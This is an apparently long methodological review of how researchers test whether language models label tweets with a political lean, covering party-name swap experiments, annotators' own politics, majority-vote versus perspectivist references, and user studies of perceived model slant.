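The correlations within each party are lower because much of the overall correlation comes from telling Democrats and Republicans apart. GPT-3.5 could do this fairly well but had little success ordering the Democrats' tweets from left to right. Törnberg's two-party test would not show this difference.

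Le Mens and Gallego estimate that the best models were as accurate as an average of four or more human raters. Rating the 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, compared with £1,626 for the human ratings. Benoit (2025) reports that models' estimates of parties' positions on six issues correlate highly with country specialists' ratings.

A correlation can't show whether a model places everything too far left. Suppose readers rate three tweets at 20, 50 and 80, while a model rates them at 5, 35 and 65. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every model score is 15 points too low. Le Mens and Gallego do not report the average difference between the models' scores and the readers', so the models could lean left or right despite the high correlations.

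Comparing only the tweets that GPT-4o scored would leave out a larger share of the Democrats' tweets than of the Republicans'. The prompt told the models to answer "NA" if a tweet had no political content, and GPT-4o scored 67% of the Republicans' tweets but only 56% of the Democrats' (our calculations). The readers' answers suggest that these omissions were largely reasonable. Tweets that GPT-4o scored had an average of 18.7 human ratings on the slider, while those it skipped had 11.6, because more readers had also seen no politics in them. Still, some readers did see politics in the skipped tweets.

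### Change the party's name and keep the text

Some experiments can detect a political influence on labels without a reference for comparison. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, first did this with human annotators. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed the parties' names, and randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the center-left Social Democrats, the center-right People's Party, the far-right Freedom Party or no party. Ten annotators labeled the statements as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration.

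Annotators labeled statements more positively when they came with the Greens' name and more negatively with the Freedom Party's. The names of the two center parties had no detectable effect. Annotators seemed to rely on the party's name mainly when a statement was ambiguous. The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction for the Freedom Party result, but a later reanalysis of the data confirms the direction given here.

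Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Each model labeled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions, and the researchers took a majority vote across the runs. The table shows, in percentage points, how naming a party changed the chance of a positive or negative label compared with naming no party.

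| Party named | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The center parties' names also affected the models. All four were more positive when shown the Social Democrats' name, and all except GPT-3.5 were more negative when shown the People's Party's name. The People's Party effect was small and was statistically significant only when the analysis adjusted for differences between statements.

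No reference label is necessary because the statement stays the same:

- effect of the name = mean label with party A named − mean label with party B named

Subtracting the same reference label from both means would not change the difference between them. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a statement is positive or neutral and still agree that the party's name changed the model's answer.

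However, the experiment does not show that the changed answer is wrong. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be welcoming or hostile. Knowing the party helps a reader interpret it. The model should use that knowledge only if the task is to label what the writer probably meant, rather than the words alone.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models prefer one side. They moved toward whatever position the named party is known for, and a politically neutral reader who knows Austria well might do that too. The same kind of knowledge probably helped GPT-4 guess politicians' parties in Törnberg's study.

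Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. But when Vallejo Vera and Driggers used 200 statements on less divisive subjects, they found no systematic differences between parties. This suggests that a party's name matters most when the party has a well-known position on the issue.

It is less certain that models rely on party names more than people do. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), estimated that the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for people and 45.6 points for models. The second figure is much larger than the 13.9 in the table because it comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between statements. Such a regression also tends to give larger effects for annotators whose answers vary less at random. The models were more consistent than the people, which could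 explain part of the difference between them.

The changes in individual labels are easier to interpret. With the Social Democrats' name added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. The human annotators changed similar shares of their neutral labels in each direction, as we would expect if they were just inconsistent.

Researchers could use the same method on tweets by telling the model that a Democrat or a Republican wrote them. But the label has to add new information. When Ng and colleagues changed the target of a stance from "Donald Trump" to "Republican Candidate Donald Trump", accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the models already associated him with the party.

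Removing names may not be enough to hide the author. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* examines how models respond to an author's dialect and the complexity of the writing, and reports significant stereotypes in the models' stance labels. MITweet's tweets have no user names, but they still contain such clues.

### Where the findings agree

The studies that label messages by the author's party or readers' ratings all find that strong models can tell most left-wing and right-wing American messages apart. The poor scores on MITweet come from older or smaller models working with unfamiliar definitions, so they don't contradict this. Across the studies, labels can depend on the prompt, the form of the stance and the supposed author, as well as the tweet's political content.

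The studies do not agree on a left lean. Small models leaned strongly left on MITweet, but GPT-4's party guesses were close to balanced, and the gaps Ng and colleagues found changed direction between collections of tweets. The slider study could have detected a general shift to the left but did not report the necessary figure. Because the studies used different models as well as different references, we cannot attribute the disagreement to the references alone.

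Qwen2.5 7B allows a closer comparison because Kotte tested it and so did Xia and colleagues, though possibly in slightly different versions. Xia and colleagues' chart shows that it nearly always chose Left on MITweet. On the abortion tweets, it labeled 43.9% Against, which is the conservative position, and most of its missing Against labels became None. A model that attributed left-wing views to almost everyone should have produced a large surplus of Favor labels instead. The extreme result on MITweet therefore probably comes from the word "Left", the schema or the mix of subjects, rather than from a general habit of reading tweets as left-wing.

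A researcher could check this by having Qwen label the 280 abortion tweets twice, first as Against, None or Favor and then as Right, Center or Left, with a prompt that explains how the two sets of labels correspond. The tweets and the reference would be the same both times, so a lean that appeared only in the second run would have to come from the label names.

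## Find out whether the annotators' own politics shaped the labels

Reference labels can lean left or right too. If most annotators were left-wing and their politics affected how they read tweets, a model could differ from their labels because it was more balanced than they were. Xia and colleagues assume that annotators with different ideologies may interpret the same text differently, and designed their adjustment method with this in mind. Researchers can test this assumption by recording annotators' politics and comparing the labels that left-leaning and right-leaning annotators give the same texts. The results are mixed, and some gaps are hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency.

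### Left-leaning and right-leaning readers of Reddit posts

In *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) used pairs of Reddit posts that mentioned the same politician, party or other political subject. One post in each pair came from someone mostly active in left-wing forums, and the other from someone mostly active in right-wing ones. Paid American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the post they thought was more likely to come from someone on the left (or on the right). Afterwards they answered questions about their politics, how often they followed election news and how well they knew Reddit.

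Of the 158 workers who passed a check of their political knowledge, 89 leaned left, 43 leaned right and 26 were in the center. Up to five of them judged each of the 630 pairs. The majority of left-leaning workers and the majority of right-leaning workers chose different posts in 28.15% of the pairs, the largest difference between any two groups in the study.

Much of that difference could be noise. Krippendorff's alpha for all workers was 0.388, which implies that two workers chosen at random disagreed about 31% of the time (our calculation, assuming they picked each of the two posts about equally often). The right-leaning "majority" was often a single person, since a group of five would include only 1.4 right-leaning workers on average. So even if politics had no effect, we would expect the two majorities to differ on somewhat less than 31% of the pairs.

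Agreement within the groups also suggests that politics did not cause most of the disagreement. If it had, workers with the same leaning should have agreed with one another much more than the whole pool did. Alpha was 0.427 among left-leaning workers, 0.372 among right-leaning workers and 0.325 among those in the center. By our calculation, the average weighted by group size is 0.395, almost the same as alpha for the whole pool.

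The better evidence for a political effect comes from the content of the posts. The two majorities differed on 53.9% of the pairs about the Republican Party and 38.9% of those about Joe Biden, but on 26.7% of those about the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. These percentages are rough because there were only about 30 pairs per subject on average. Workers were also less likely to attribute a post to their own side if it openly abused an opponent. For example, right-leaning workers were less likely than left-leaning ones to attribute a crude insult against Biden to the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that people wanted to present their own side well. If annotators of tweets do the same, they will tend to label hostile tweets as coming from the side they oppose.

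### Clear and vague statements by parties

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, varied the text as well as comparing the readers. They ran an experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and repeated it with 2,000 Americans in 2023. They preregistered the Dutch experiment, which means that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

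Participants read sentences about four issues and decided whether the party in each sentence was in favor, against or took no stance. Some saw a clear sentence, such as one in which Republicans say "immigration should be made more difficult". Others saw a vague one, in which Republicans say "many immigrants are crossing our borders". The researchers also replaced the party's name with "X" for some participants. They measured each person's distance from the party on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right):

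- ideological distance = |participant's position − party's position|

The researchers expected people to misjudge parties far from their own views, but found no meaningful effect in either country. In the Netherlands, each extra point of distance raised the chance of a correct answer by about 0.2 percentage points, the opposite of what they expected. They also found no meaningful effect from whether participants agreed with the statement, had voted for the party, or were left-wing or right-wing.

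Ideology had small and inconsistent effects on answers about the vague sentences. Under the strict definition, the correct answer was that the party took no stance, but most participants inferred one. Dutch participants far from the party were about 10 percentage points more likely to be correct than those close to it. In the United States, greater distance lowered the chance of a correct answer by about five points, but only under a looser definition that also accepted inferred positions. The researchers had not preregistered the looser definition or the American experiment, and the paper is inconsistent about which effects matched their predictions. The abstract's claim that ideology "can interfere with annotators' judgment" is stronger than these results support.

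Wording affected the answers much more than the participants' politics did. In an exploratory analysis, vague wording lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 45 percentage points when participants saw the party's name and by 30 when they saw "X" instead. This fits Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's finding that annotators rely on party names mainly when a statement is ambiguous. But hiding the name did not change how much the participants' own ideology mattered.

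### Misogynistic tweets

The largest gap comes from a study of hate speech, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 140 tweets directed at authors, journalists and activists. Experts considered 50 (36%) to be hate speech. The researchers had 109 American workers label 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then label another 15 as one of five kinds of hate speech or none. The table compares the 39 left-leaning workers with the 47 right-leaning ones.

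| Task | Measure | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two options | Labeled as hate speech | 28.9% | 41.5% |
| Two options | Agreed with the experts | 70.3% | 62.6% |
| Six options | Labeled as hate speech | 45.4% | 68.1% |
| Six options | Agreed with the experts | 68.7% | 53.6% |

All four differences are statistically significant. They could mean that right-leaning workers had a broader idea of misogyny, but careless answers would produce a similar pattern. Someone who clicked at random would label 50% of the tweets as hate speech in the first task and 83% in the second, where five of the six options were kinds of hate speech. A group with more careless workers would therefore label more tweets as hate speech in both tasks, especially the second, and would agree less with the experts.

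The personality questionnaires partly support this explanation. In the second task, workers who scored higher on conscientiousness labeled fewer tweets as hate speech (correlation −0.484) and agreed with the experts more often (0.381). Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded workers who failed attention checks, but agreement among the rest was still very low, with an alpha of about 0.15 in both tasks.

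The number of options also changed the labels. Of the tweets that the experts considered harmless, workers labeled 28% as hate speech in the first task and 50% in the second (our calculations). That increase is larger than the 12.6-point gap between left-leaning and right-leaning workers in the first task.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) shows a clearer link between politics and the content of the text. Conservative raters judged posts in African American English to be more offensive and more racist than other raters did. They judged posts the same way when these contained a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed and whose meaning depends heavily on who uses it. These judgments are harder to attribute to carelessness, because they were associated with specific beliefs as well as with political leaning.

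### Comments about vaccines

*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026) used 201 annotators and had a Democrat, a Republican and an Independent label each of 2,000 YouTube comments. The annotators decided whose experience a comment described (the writer's, another person's or nobody's in particular), whether that person was vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret about vaccination. The table shows agreement as kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The last column gives the probability, if party had no effect, of party differences at least as large as those observed.

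| Question | All three | Democrat and Republican | Democrat and Independent | Republican and Independent | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whose experience | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.0001 |
| Vaccinated | 0.427 | 0.438 | 0.429 | 0.433 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.448 | 0.425 | 0.497 | 0.368 | 0.21 |

Annotators' party affected their answers only to the question of whose experience the comment described. That question also had the highest agreement, and Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on it about as often as either group agreed with Independents. With 6,000 judgments, a test can detect very small differences. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, is only about 0.04 (our calculation, assuming the test used every judgment).

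The p-value for regret is less reassuring than it looks, because Stanley and colleagues tested whether the groups used each label equally often. That test would miss disagreements that cancel out, as Zephyr's errors did on the hateful tweets. Republicans' regret labels agreed less with the other groups' labels than those groups' labels agreed with each other, though Stanley and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

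### Errors can favor one side without partisan annotators

MITweet's annotators first judged whether a tweet was Related to a facet. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, studied a similar decision. They told 468 American workers that they were moderating a real website that banned political content, then showed them tweets from a Russian influence campaign. The workers' political party had no statistically significant effect on whether their answers matched those of two experts.

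When asked whether a tweet was political, workers answered correctly for 83% of tweets from accounts aimed at conservatives but only 69% of tweets from accounts aimed at liberals. Reference labels can therefore be less accurate for one side's tweets even if annotators from both parties make similar mistakes.

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues also combined workers into teams of two or three and counted a tweet as political if at least one member said it was. Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of being correct. But teams of three are more likely to be mixed than teams of two, and the analysis did not adjust for team size, so the extra member could explain part of the advantage.

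News articles seem to show a similar difference between the two sides. For *BiasLab* (Solaiman, 2025), two workers read extracts from each of 300 American articles and rated their tone toward the Republican and Democratic parties. Based on these ratings, 56% of articles from left-leaning outlets were correctly identified as Left, but only 44% of articles from right-leaning outlets as Right. GPT-4o's most common error was also labeling articles from right-leaning outlets as Left. Solaiman concludes that both people and the model tend to misread subtly right-leaning news.

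The sample makes this tendency look stronger than it was. It contains 202 articles from right-leaning outlets and 98 from left-leaning ones, so workers had about twice as many chances to mistake Right for Left as the reverse. We estimate from the published scores that they gave the opposite label to about 19% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 17% of those from left-leaning outlets. There was a bigger difference in the share of articles they labeled Center or disagreed about, which was 37% for right-leaning outlets and 27% for left-leaning ones. Some of those articles may have been neutral despite their source.

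A mostly left-leaning group of workers might have caused the remaining difference, but Solaiman did not record the workers' politics. We therefore cannot tell from this study whether politics influenced their ratings.

### What the tasks with an effect have in common

Whether a task is factual or subjective does not explain these results well. The party effect was significant when annotators identified whose experience a comment described, but not when they judged regret, which takes more interpretation. Political subject matter alone does not explain the results either, since van der Velden and colleagues found almost no effect when a party's position was clear.

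Annotators' politics seem more likely to affect labels when the text leaves something out and readers fill the gap with their political associations. This would explain why Shen and Rosé's left-leaning and right-leaning workers disagreed so often about prominent politicians and parties. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) partly supports this explanation. In news articles, a positive or negative tone toward Hillary Clinton or the Republican Party changed the ideology that readers perceived, while the tone toward elections or politics in general did not. However, human experts and language models responded in the same directions, so a famous name can also affect a label through associations that most readers share, whatever their politics.

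Instructions also affect how much annotators' backgrounds shape their labels. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, had people from four demographic backgrounds mark the arguments in the same documents, using four different sets of guidelines. The differences between the groups varied widely with the guidelines, and task complexity did not explain the variation.

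Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviews with nine workers suggest one reason. One worker said they would use their own idea of hate speech if told only to "annotate hate speech", but would follow a definition if given one. Several workers put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because they wanted to be paid. But one experienced worker thought researchers were paying for their experience, and so felt freer to use their own judgment.

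By this reasoning, MITweet's written definitions and training should have limited the influence of the annotators' politics. That influence is most likely to remain in the labels for tweets that only imply a position, and in choices between Center and either Left or Right, which are harder to standardize because the schema does not define Center. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning annotators would not detect a convention that all of them had learned in training.

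### Ask annotators what other people would answer

One proposed remedy is to ask annotators to label statements as they think most other annotators would, a method called belief elicitation. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which workers labeled statements more consistently when they had to answer this way.

*Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) describes two experiments that tested belief elicitation on a total of 1,590 Democrats and Republicans. Participants judged whether statements were arguments, using a simple definition. The researchers compared people's own judgments with their beliefs about how others would judge the same statements. In the two experiments, the gap between the parties' medians was 0.15 and 0.14 for people's own judgments, but only 0.02 and 0.01 for their beliefs about others' judgments.

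The method can work because two people who disagree about a statement may still have similar ideas of how the public would divide over it. It also helps small groups. With fewer than 19 annotators, averaging their beliefs about the public's judgments came closer to the population's average judgment than averaging their own judgments did. Most datasets have far fewer annotators per text, and MITweet had three.

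However, the researchers used only a few statements and chose them because they expected the parties to differ on them, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary texts. People also tend to exaggerate the views of the other party. If Democrats and Republicans share the same mistaken picture of the public, their labels will agree but still be wrong.

The method also changes the meaning of a Left label, which would show that annotators expect others to read the tweet as left-wing, even if the annotators themselves disagree. For MITweet, "others" would have to be people who know the schema, because the general public would not call militarism left-wing. A researcher could collect both the annotators' own readings and their predictions for a sample of tweets, then check whether left-leaning and right-leaning annotators differ less in their predictions.

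### What a dataset must record

Several datasets lack the information needed to check whether annotators' politics affected the labels. *Quantifying Media Influence on Covid-19 Mask-Wearing Beliefs* (2024) used annotators from a single university campus that tends to lean liberal, and did not record their politics. It recommends measuring annotators' political leanings before they begin. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that political identity and gender were associated with different labels for American images and Dutch texts, and recommends collecting demographic information for every kind of annotation task.

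The table lists what a researcher needs for the check and whether MITweet provides it.

| Information | Why it matters | Available for MITweet? |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's separate answer | A majority vote hides the minority's answer | No |
| An anonymous ID for each annotator | Shows whether the same person often labels tweets further left or right than others do | No |
| Each annotator's politics | Makes it possible to compare left-leaning and right-leaning annotators | No |
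| Texts that failed the agreement check | Political disagreement may be most common in them | No |
| How the researchers assigned texts | Without random assignment, the groups may have labeled different kinds of text | Yes, the three annotators were a random choice |

One question about politics may not be enough. Shen and Rosé asked workers both where they stood between liberal and conservative and how strongly they identified with each of seven parties. The timing of the questions also matters, because asking people about themselves first can influence their later answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues therefore left their questions until the end. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues asked theirs first and also displayed each worker's political orientation on the screen during the task, which could have made workers think more about politics than they normally would.

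The group also needs enough annotators from each side. In *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a Dutch news dataset that did record political leaning, nearly half the annotators identified as left-leaning and only about 20% as right-leaning. If a group were 80% left-leaning and 20% right-leaning, three randomly chosen annotators would include both sides for only 48% of the texts, compared with 75% if the group were evenly split (our calculations). Close agreement among annotators with similar politics does not rule out a shared lean in their labels.

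Anonymous annotator IDs and each person's separate answers would allow a partial check, even without a record of the annotators' politics. Because annotators were chosen at random, a researcher could compare each person's labels with the other two people's labels for the same tweets. Anyone whose labels were consistently further left or right would stand out, although the cause could be a different understanding of the schema. MITweet's release does not allow this check. Liu and colleagues could do it themselves if they kept the original answers, but to test for a political effect, they would also need to find out the politics of their 56 annotators.

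## Decide whose judgment counts as the reference

Even if researchers know every annotator's politics, they still have to decide whose labels count as correct. They could instead label each tweet by its author's party, or keep every annotator's answer without choosing a correct one. These options measure different things, so the same model can score as left-leaning under one and right-leaning under another.

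The term "ground truth" makes it easy to forget that someone has to choose whose judgment counts. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* quotes a definition from remote sensing, where the term means information measured directly at ground level rather than interpreted from data collected at a distance. A forester can walk to the trees in a satellite photograph and identify them. Researchers can't check a tweet's political label this way, because somebody always has to interpret its words or decide what its author's record implies.

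### The author's party or voting record

The argument for labeling tweets by their author's politics is that readers' judgments can't distort the labels. American politicians' parties are public, and their votes allow finer distinctions. *Late Fusion with Triplet Margin Objective for Multimodal Ideology Prediction and Analysis* (2022) uses a score based on each politician's voting history. Politicians below −0.2 count as left, those above 0.2 as right and the rest as center. This labeled 57,093 tweets by 1,422 politicians without anyone having to read the tweets.

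The main objection is that the label describes the author and may not be evident from the text, as with the Republican's message about Down Syndrome Awareness Month.

The problem is worse for ordinary users, because researchers often infer their politics from the accounts or forums those users interact with. Shen and Rosé point out that people also seek out communities they disagree with, and that a writer may have no reason to reveal a political position in a particular conversation.

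They also measured how much the choice of reference matters by testing a version of BERT on the same pairs of Reddit posts that their workers had judged. Its F1 score was 69.3 when the reference came from the posters' forum activity, but 56.8 when it came from the workers' majority judgment. Noisy answers from the workers do not seem to explain the whole gap, because the scores were still 70.2 and 58.6 on the 459 pairs where at least 75% of workers agreed.

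### Trained annotators with a written schema

A written schema helps annotators settle disagreements and lets another team repeat the work. Researchers can also give the same definitions to a model. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) calls this the prescriptive approach, in which the guidelines encode one shared view. The descriptive approach instead collects people's different beliefs.

Sinno and colleagues, in *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* (2021), took the prescriptive approach with news. A political scientist developed the annotation manual, and three linguists spent 150 hours annotating and resolved all their disagreements. Predicting their labels was a different task from predicting labels based on the news outlet, although the two were correlated.

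The objection to using a schema as the reference is that it can differ from what most people mean by left and right. MITweet's schema, for example, puts militarism on the left.

Training does not remove the need for judgment, either. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) cites research in which trained coders disagreed systematically, which affected the resulting estimates of political positions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* points out that annotators do not usually record which guideline led them to a label. We therefore can't tell whether MITweet's annotators chose a label because of the definition or because of the tweet's tone.

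### A majority of ordinary readers

Ordinary readers are the obvious choice if the aim is to learn how the public understands a tweet. They need no schema, and averaging enough of their ratings gives stable results, as Le Mens and Gallego found with about 20 ratings per tweet.

The people available to label tweets may not resemble the public. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk are disproportionately young and white. Many projects also let each person label as many texts as they like, so a few prolific workers can supply most of the labels.

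Taking the majority vote also discards the minority's answers, even when the minority is large. Suppose that for each of 100 tweets, 60% of readers would choose Left and 40% would choose Center. With enough readers, the majority label is Left for every tweet, so the mean reference label is −1, while the average of all readers' labels is −0.6. A model that labels 60 of the tweets Left and 40 Center has a net lean of zero against the average, but +0.4 against the majority vote. The average is therefore the better reference for studying how the public reads tweets.

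Sometimes a minority of annotators is also better placed to judge. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that whether a statement is offensive to a group depends on what that group's members think, and they may be a small fraction of the annotators. They built a model that predicts how the people a text targets would rate it. This argument is weaker for political lean. Republicans may know best whether a tweet insults Republicans, but they have no special authority over whether a tweet about taxes is left-wing.

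### A panel balanced by politics or matched to a population

A politically balanced panel prevents one side from determining the reference by outnumbering the other. Researchers can recruit equal numbers from each side, or give the two sides equal weight afterwards:

- balanced reference = ½ × mean label from left-leaning annotators + ½ × mean label from right-leaning annotators

Suppose left-leaning annotators give a set of tweets a mean label of −0.8 and right-leaning annotators give it −0.2. The balanced reference is −0.5. If we pooled annotators in the same proportions as Shen and Rosé's study, which had 89 on the left and 43 on the right, the mean would be −0.6. A model with a mean label of −0.55 would lean left by the balanced reference and right by the pooled one.

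A panel matched to a population includes independents and gives a larger party more weight. It suits questions about how Americans in general read tweets. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) recommends choosing annotators with a reference population in mind and recording their attributes, which lets researchers check the match.

The main objection to a balanced panel is that the midpoint between two parties is not politically neutral. It depends on the country and the year, and it moves if one party changes its views. Balancing by party can also miss whatever causes the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite a hate speech study in which people's social media use and whether they saw toxic content as a problem helped predict their labels, while gender and education did not.

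### Keep every annotator's label

Perspectivism is the view that annotators can reasonably label the same text differently, and that researchers should keep those differences. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts a single correct answer for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" for cases like the second because it implies that someone must be wrong. Labels that result from lapses of attention still count as errors.

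*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) makes a similar case against majority voting, because annotators' systematic differences often reflect their values. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) objects to removing texts with low agreement, because human speech is naturally ambiguous and much of it would be lost. MITweet's researchers did both, taking majority votes and discarding about a quarter of the tweets they had annotated.

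Keeping the annotators' labels separate also lets researchers calculate a majority vote later, whereas they could not recover the separate labels from a majority vote. They can still report a single figure, because if all annotators label the same tweets, the average of the model's net leans against each annotator equals its net lean against their average label.

The hardest objection is that a strange label may be a mistake. If one annotator labels a sarcastic tweet Right and everyone else labels it Left, that person may have a different view of politics or may have missed the joke. Plank acknowledges that errors are hard to separate from meaningful variation. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including some texts so clear that no reasonable person could disagree about them. This would help identify careless annotators, but not attentive ones who occasionally miss a joke.

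Perspectivist methods may also predict unusual annotators' ratings poorly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several kinds of algorithms that predict how different people will rate a text. The algorithms generally did better on annotators who tended to agree with others, but a method meant to preserve minority views needs to work for the people who hold them. Some of the outliers may have been careless, which would make their ratings hard for any method to predict.

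Another problem is the number of annotators needed to compare groups. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 American adults, with a median of about 65 people per image. To check whether the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings was reliable, Sirotkina randomly split each party's raters in half and measured the gap in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.27 for the gap between age groups and 0.20 for the gap between men and women. Collecting 65 labels for every tweet in MITweet would take about 819,000 judgments for a single facet, compared with 38,000 for three labels per tweet (our calculations).

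*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes two versions of perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers consider several perspectives during annotation but still settle on one label. In the strong version, the model's output also reflects those perspectives. Sirotkina recommends the weak version for factual tasks, such as detecting events, and the strong version for evaluative tasks, such as judging tone.

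Whether an annotator can label a tweet's politics incorrectly depends on the instructions. An annotator who has MITweet's definitions and labels pacifism Left has made a mistake. But if the instructions only ask whether a tweet is left-wing, two people can answer differently without either being wrong. Perspectivism therefore suits ratings without definitions, such as Le Mens and Gallego's, better than it suits MITweet.

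### Ask users whether the model is slanted

The largest study to use ordinary people as the reference had them judge what models write. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including transgender rights, school vouchers and the death penalty. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them, and rated their slant. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) puts the total at 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 per person (our calculation).

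Raters from both parties perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which was the smallest. When the researchers told models to be neutral, raters perceived less bias and considered the answers better.

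In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Every model except Google's Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and xAI's Grok scored furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarizes a Washington Post test of newer models, which had similar results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. However, the test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side.

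Hall uses people as judges because, he says, "there is no ground truth" on contested political issues. He criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models to grade political bias, partly because models' grades often differ from people's perceptions. The same objection applies to using one model's labels as the reference for another's. If both models place tweets too far left, their labels will match and the comparison will not reveal the lean.

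But perceptions have limits as a standard. Hall acknowledges that an answer can be factually correct without seeming neutral, and vice versa. Because the parties agreed, Republicans' own politics probably didn't produce the whole result, but associations that most Americans share, such as treating any mention of fairness as left-wing, could still have contributed.

### What this means for labeling tweets

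Parts of the study's design would work for tweets. Researchers could recruit raters from both parties, hide where each label came from, and report each party's results separately. If Democrats and Republicans both think a model's labels are too far left, that is much stronger evidence of bias than a complaint from one party.

The result does not carry over to labeling tweets. In the users' study, people judged the model's words, and a neutral answer scored zero. When a model labels tweets, it classifies other people's words, and its labels should match the tweets rather than be neutral. If it receives 100 left-wing tweets, it should label all 100 Left. A person with strong left-wing views can do this accurately, and perhaps so can a model whose own answers sound left-wing. Even if the model's political leaning does affect its labels, assimilation and contrast would shift them in opposite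 directions.

One could adapt the design by showing people a tweet with a label and asking whether the label is too far left, too far right or about right. Some labels would come from the model and others from human annotators, and raters wouldn't be told which. Raters might object to many of the human labels too, so the useful figure is how much more often they call the model's labels too far left than the human labels. Seeing a label could influence people's judgment, so a separate group should label the same tweets without seeing any existing labels.

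### One abortion tweet with five references

Liu and colleagues give the example of a tweet about Roe v. Wade that defends abortion but also affirms the sanctity of life. If a model labels it Left, whether that label counts as evidence of bias can depend on whose judgment is the reference.

Only the MITweet labels in the table below are real. We do not know the author's party, and nobody has published ordinary readers' ratings of this tweet. We assume that 30% of left-leaning readers would label it Left and 70% Center, because they notice the concession to the pro-life side, and that 80% of right-leaning readers would label it Left and 20% Center, because they notice the defense of abortion.

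| Reference | "Correct" label | Result for a model that answers Left |
|---|---|---|
| Author's party | Left for a Democrat, Right for a Republican | Correct or a reversal |
| MITweet's trained annotators | Left on Ethical Pursuit and Social Development, Right on Personal Right | Correct on two facets, a reversal on the third |
| Majority of 100 readers, 70 of them left-leaning | Center, by 55 to 45 | One step too far left |
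| Panel of 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning readers | Left, by 55 to 45 | Correct |
| Every reader's label kept | No single label | Matches 30% of left-leaning and 80% of right-leaning readers |

The two groups of readers hold the same opinions in both panels. Changing the number of readers from each group changes the majority label from Center to Left but moves the average label only from −0.45 to −0.55.

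The model also agrees more often with right-leaning annotators, although its label is Left. Agreement with one side's annotators is therefore poor evidence that a model shares that side's politics.

### Choose the reference that fits the conclusion

Before collecting labels, researchers should write down the conclusion they hope to draw and ask whose disagreement would prove it wrong. The public's opinion is irrelevant if the conclusion is that a model misapplies a codebook, as is the codebook if the conclusion is that the model misunderstands the public.

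| Question | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Does the model apply this codebook? | Trained annotators who used the codebook |
| Does it read tweets as Americans do? | Average label from a sample matched to the US population |
| Does it treat both sides alike? | A politically balanced panel, with separate error rates for left-wing and right-wing tweets |
| Can it tell which side an author is on? | The author's party or voting record |
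| Whose readings do its labels resemble? | Each annotator's own label, with a record of the annotator's politics |

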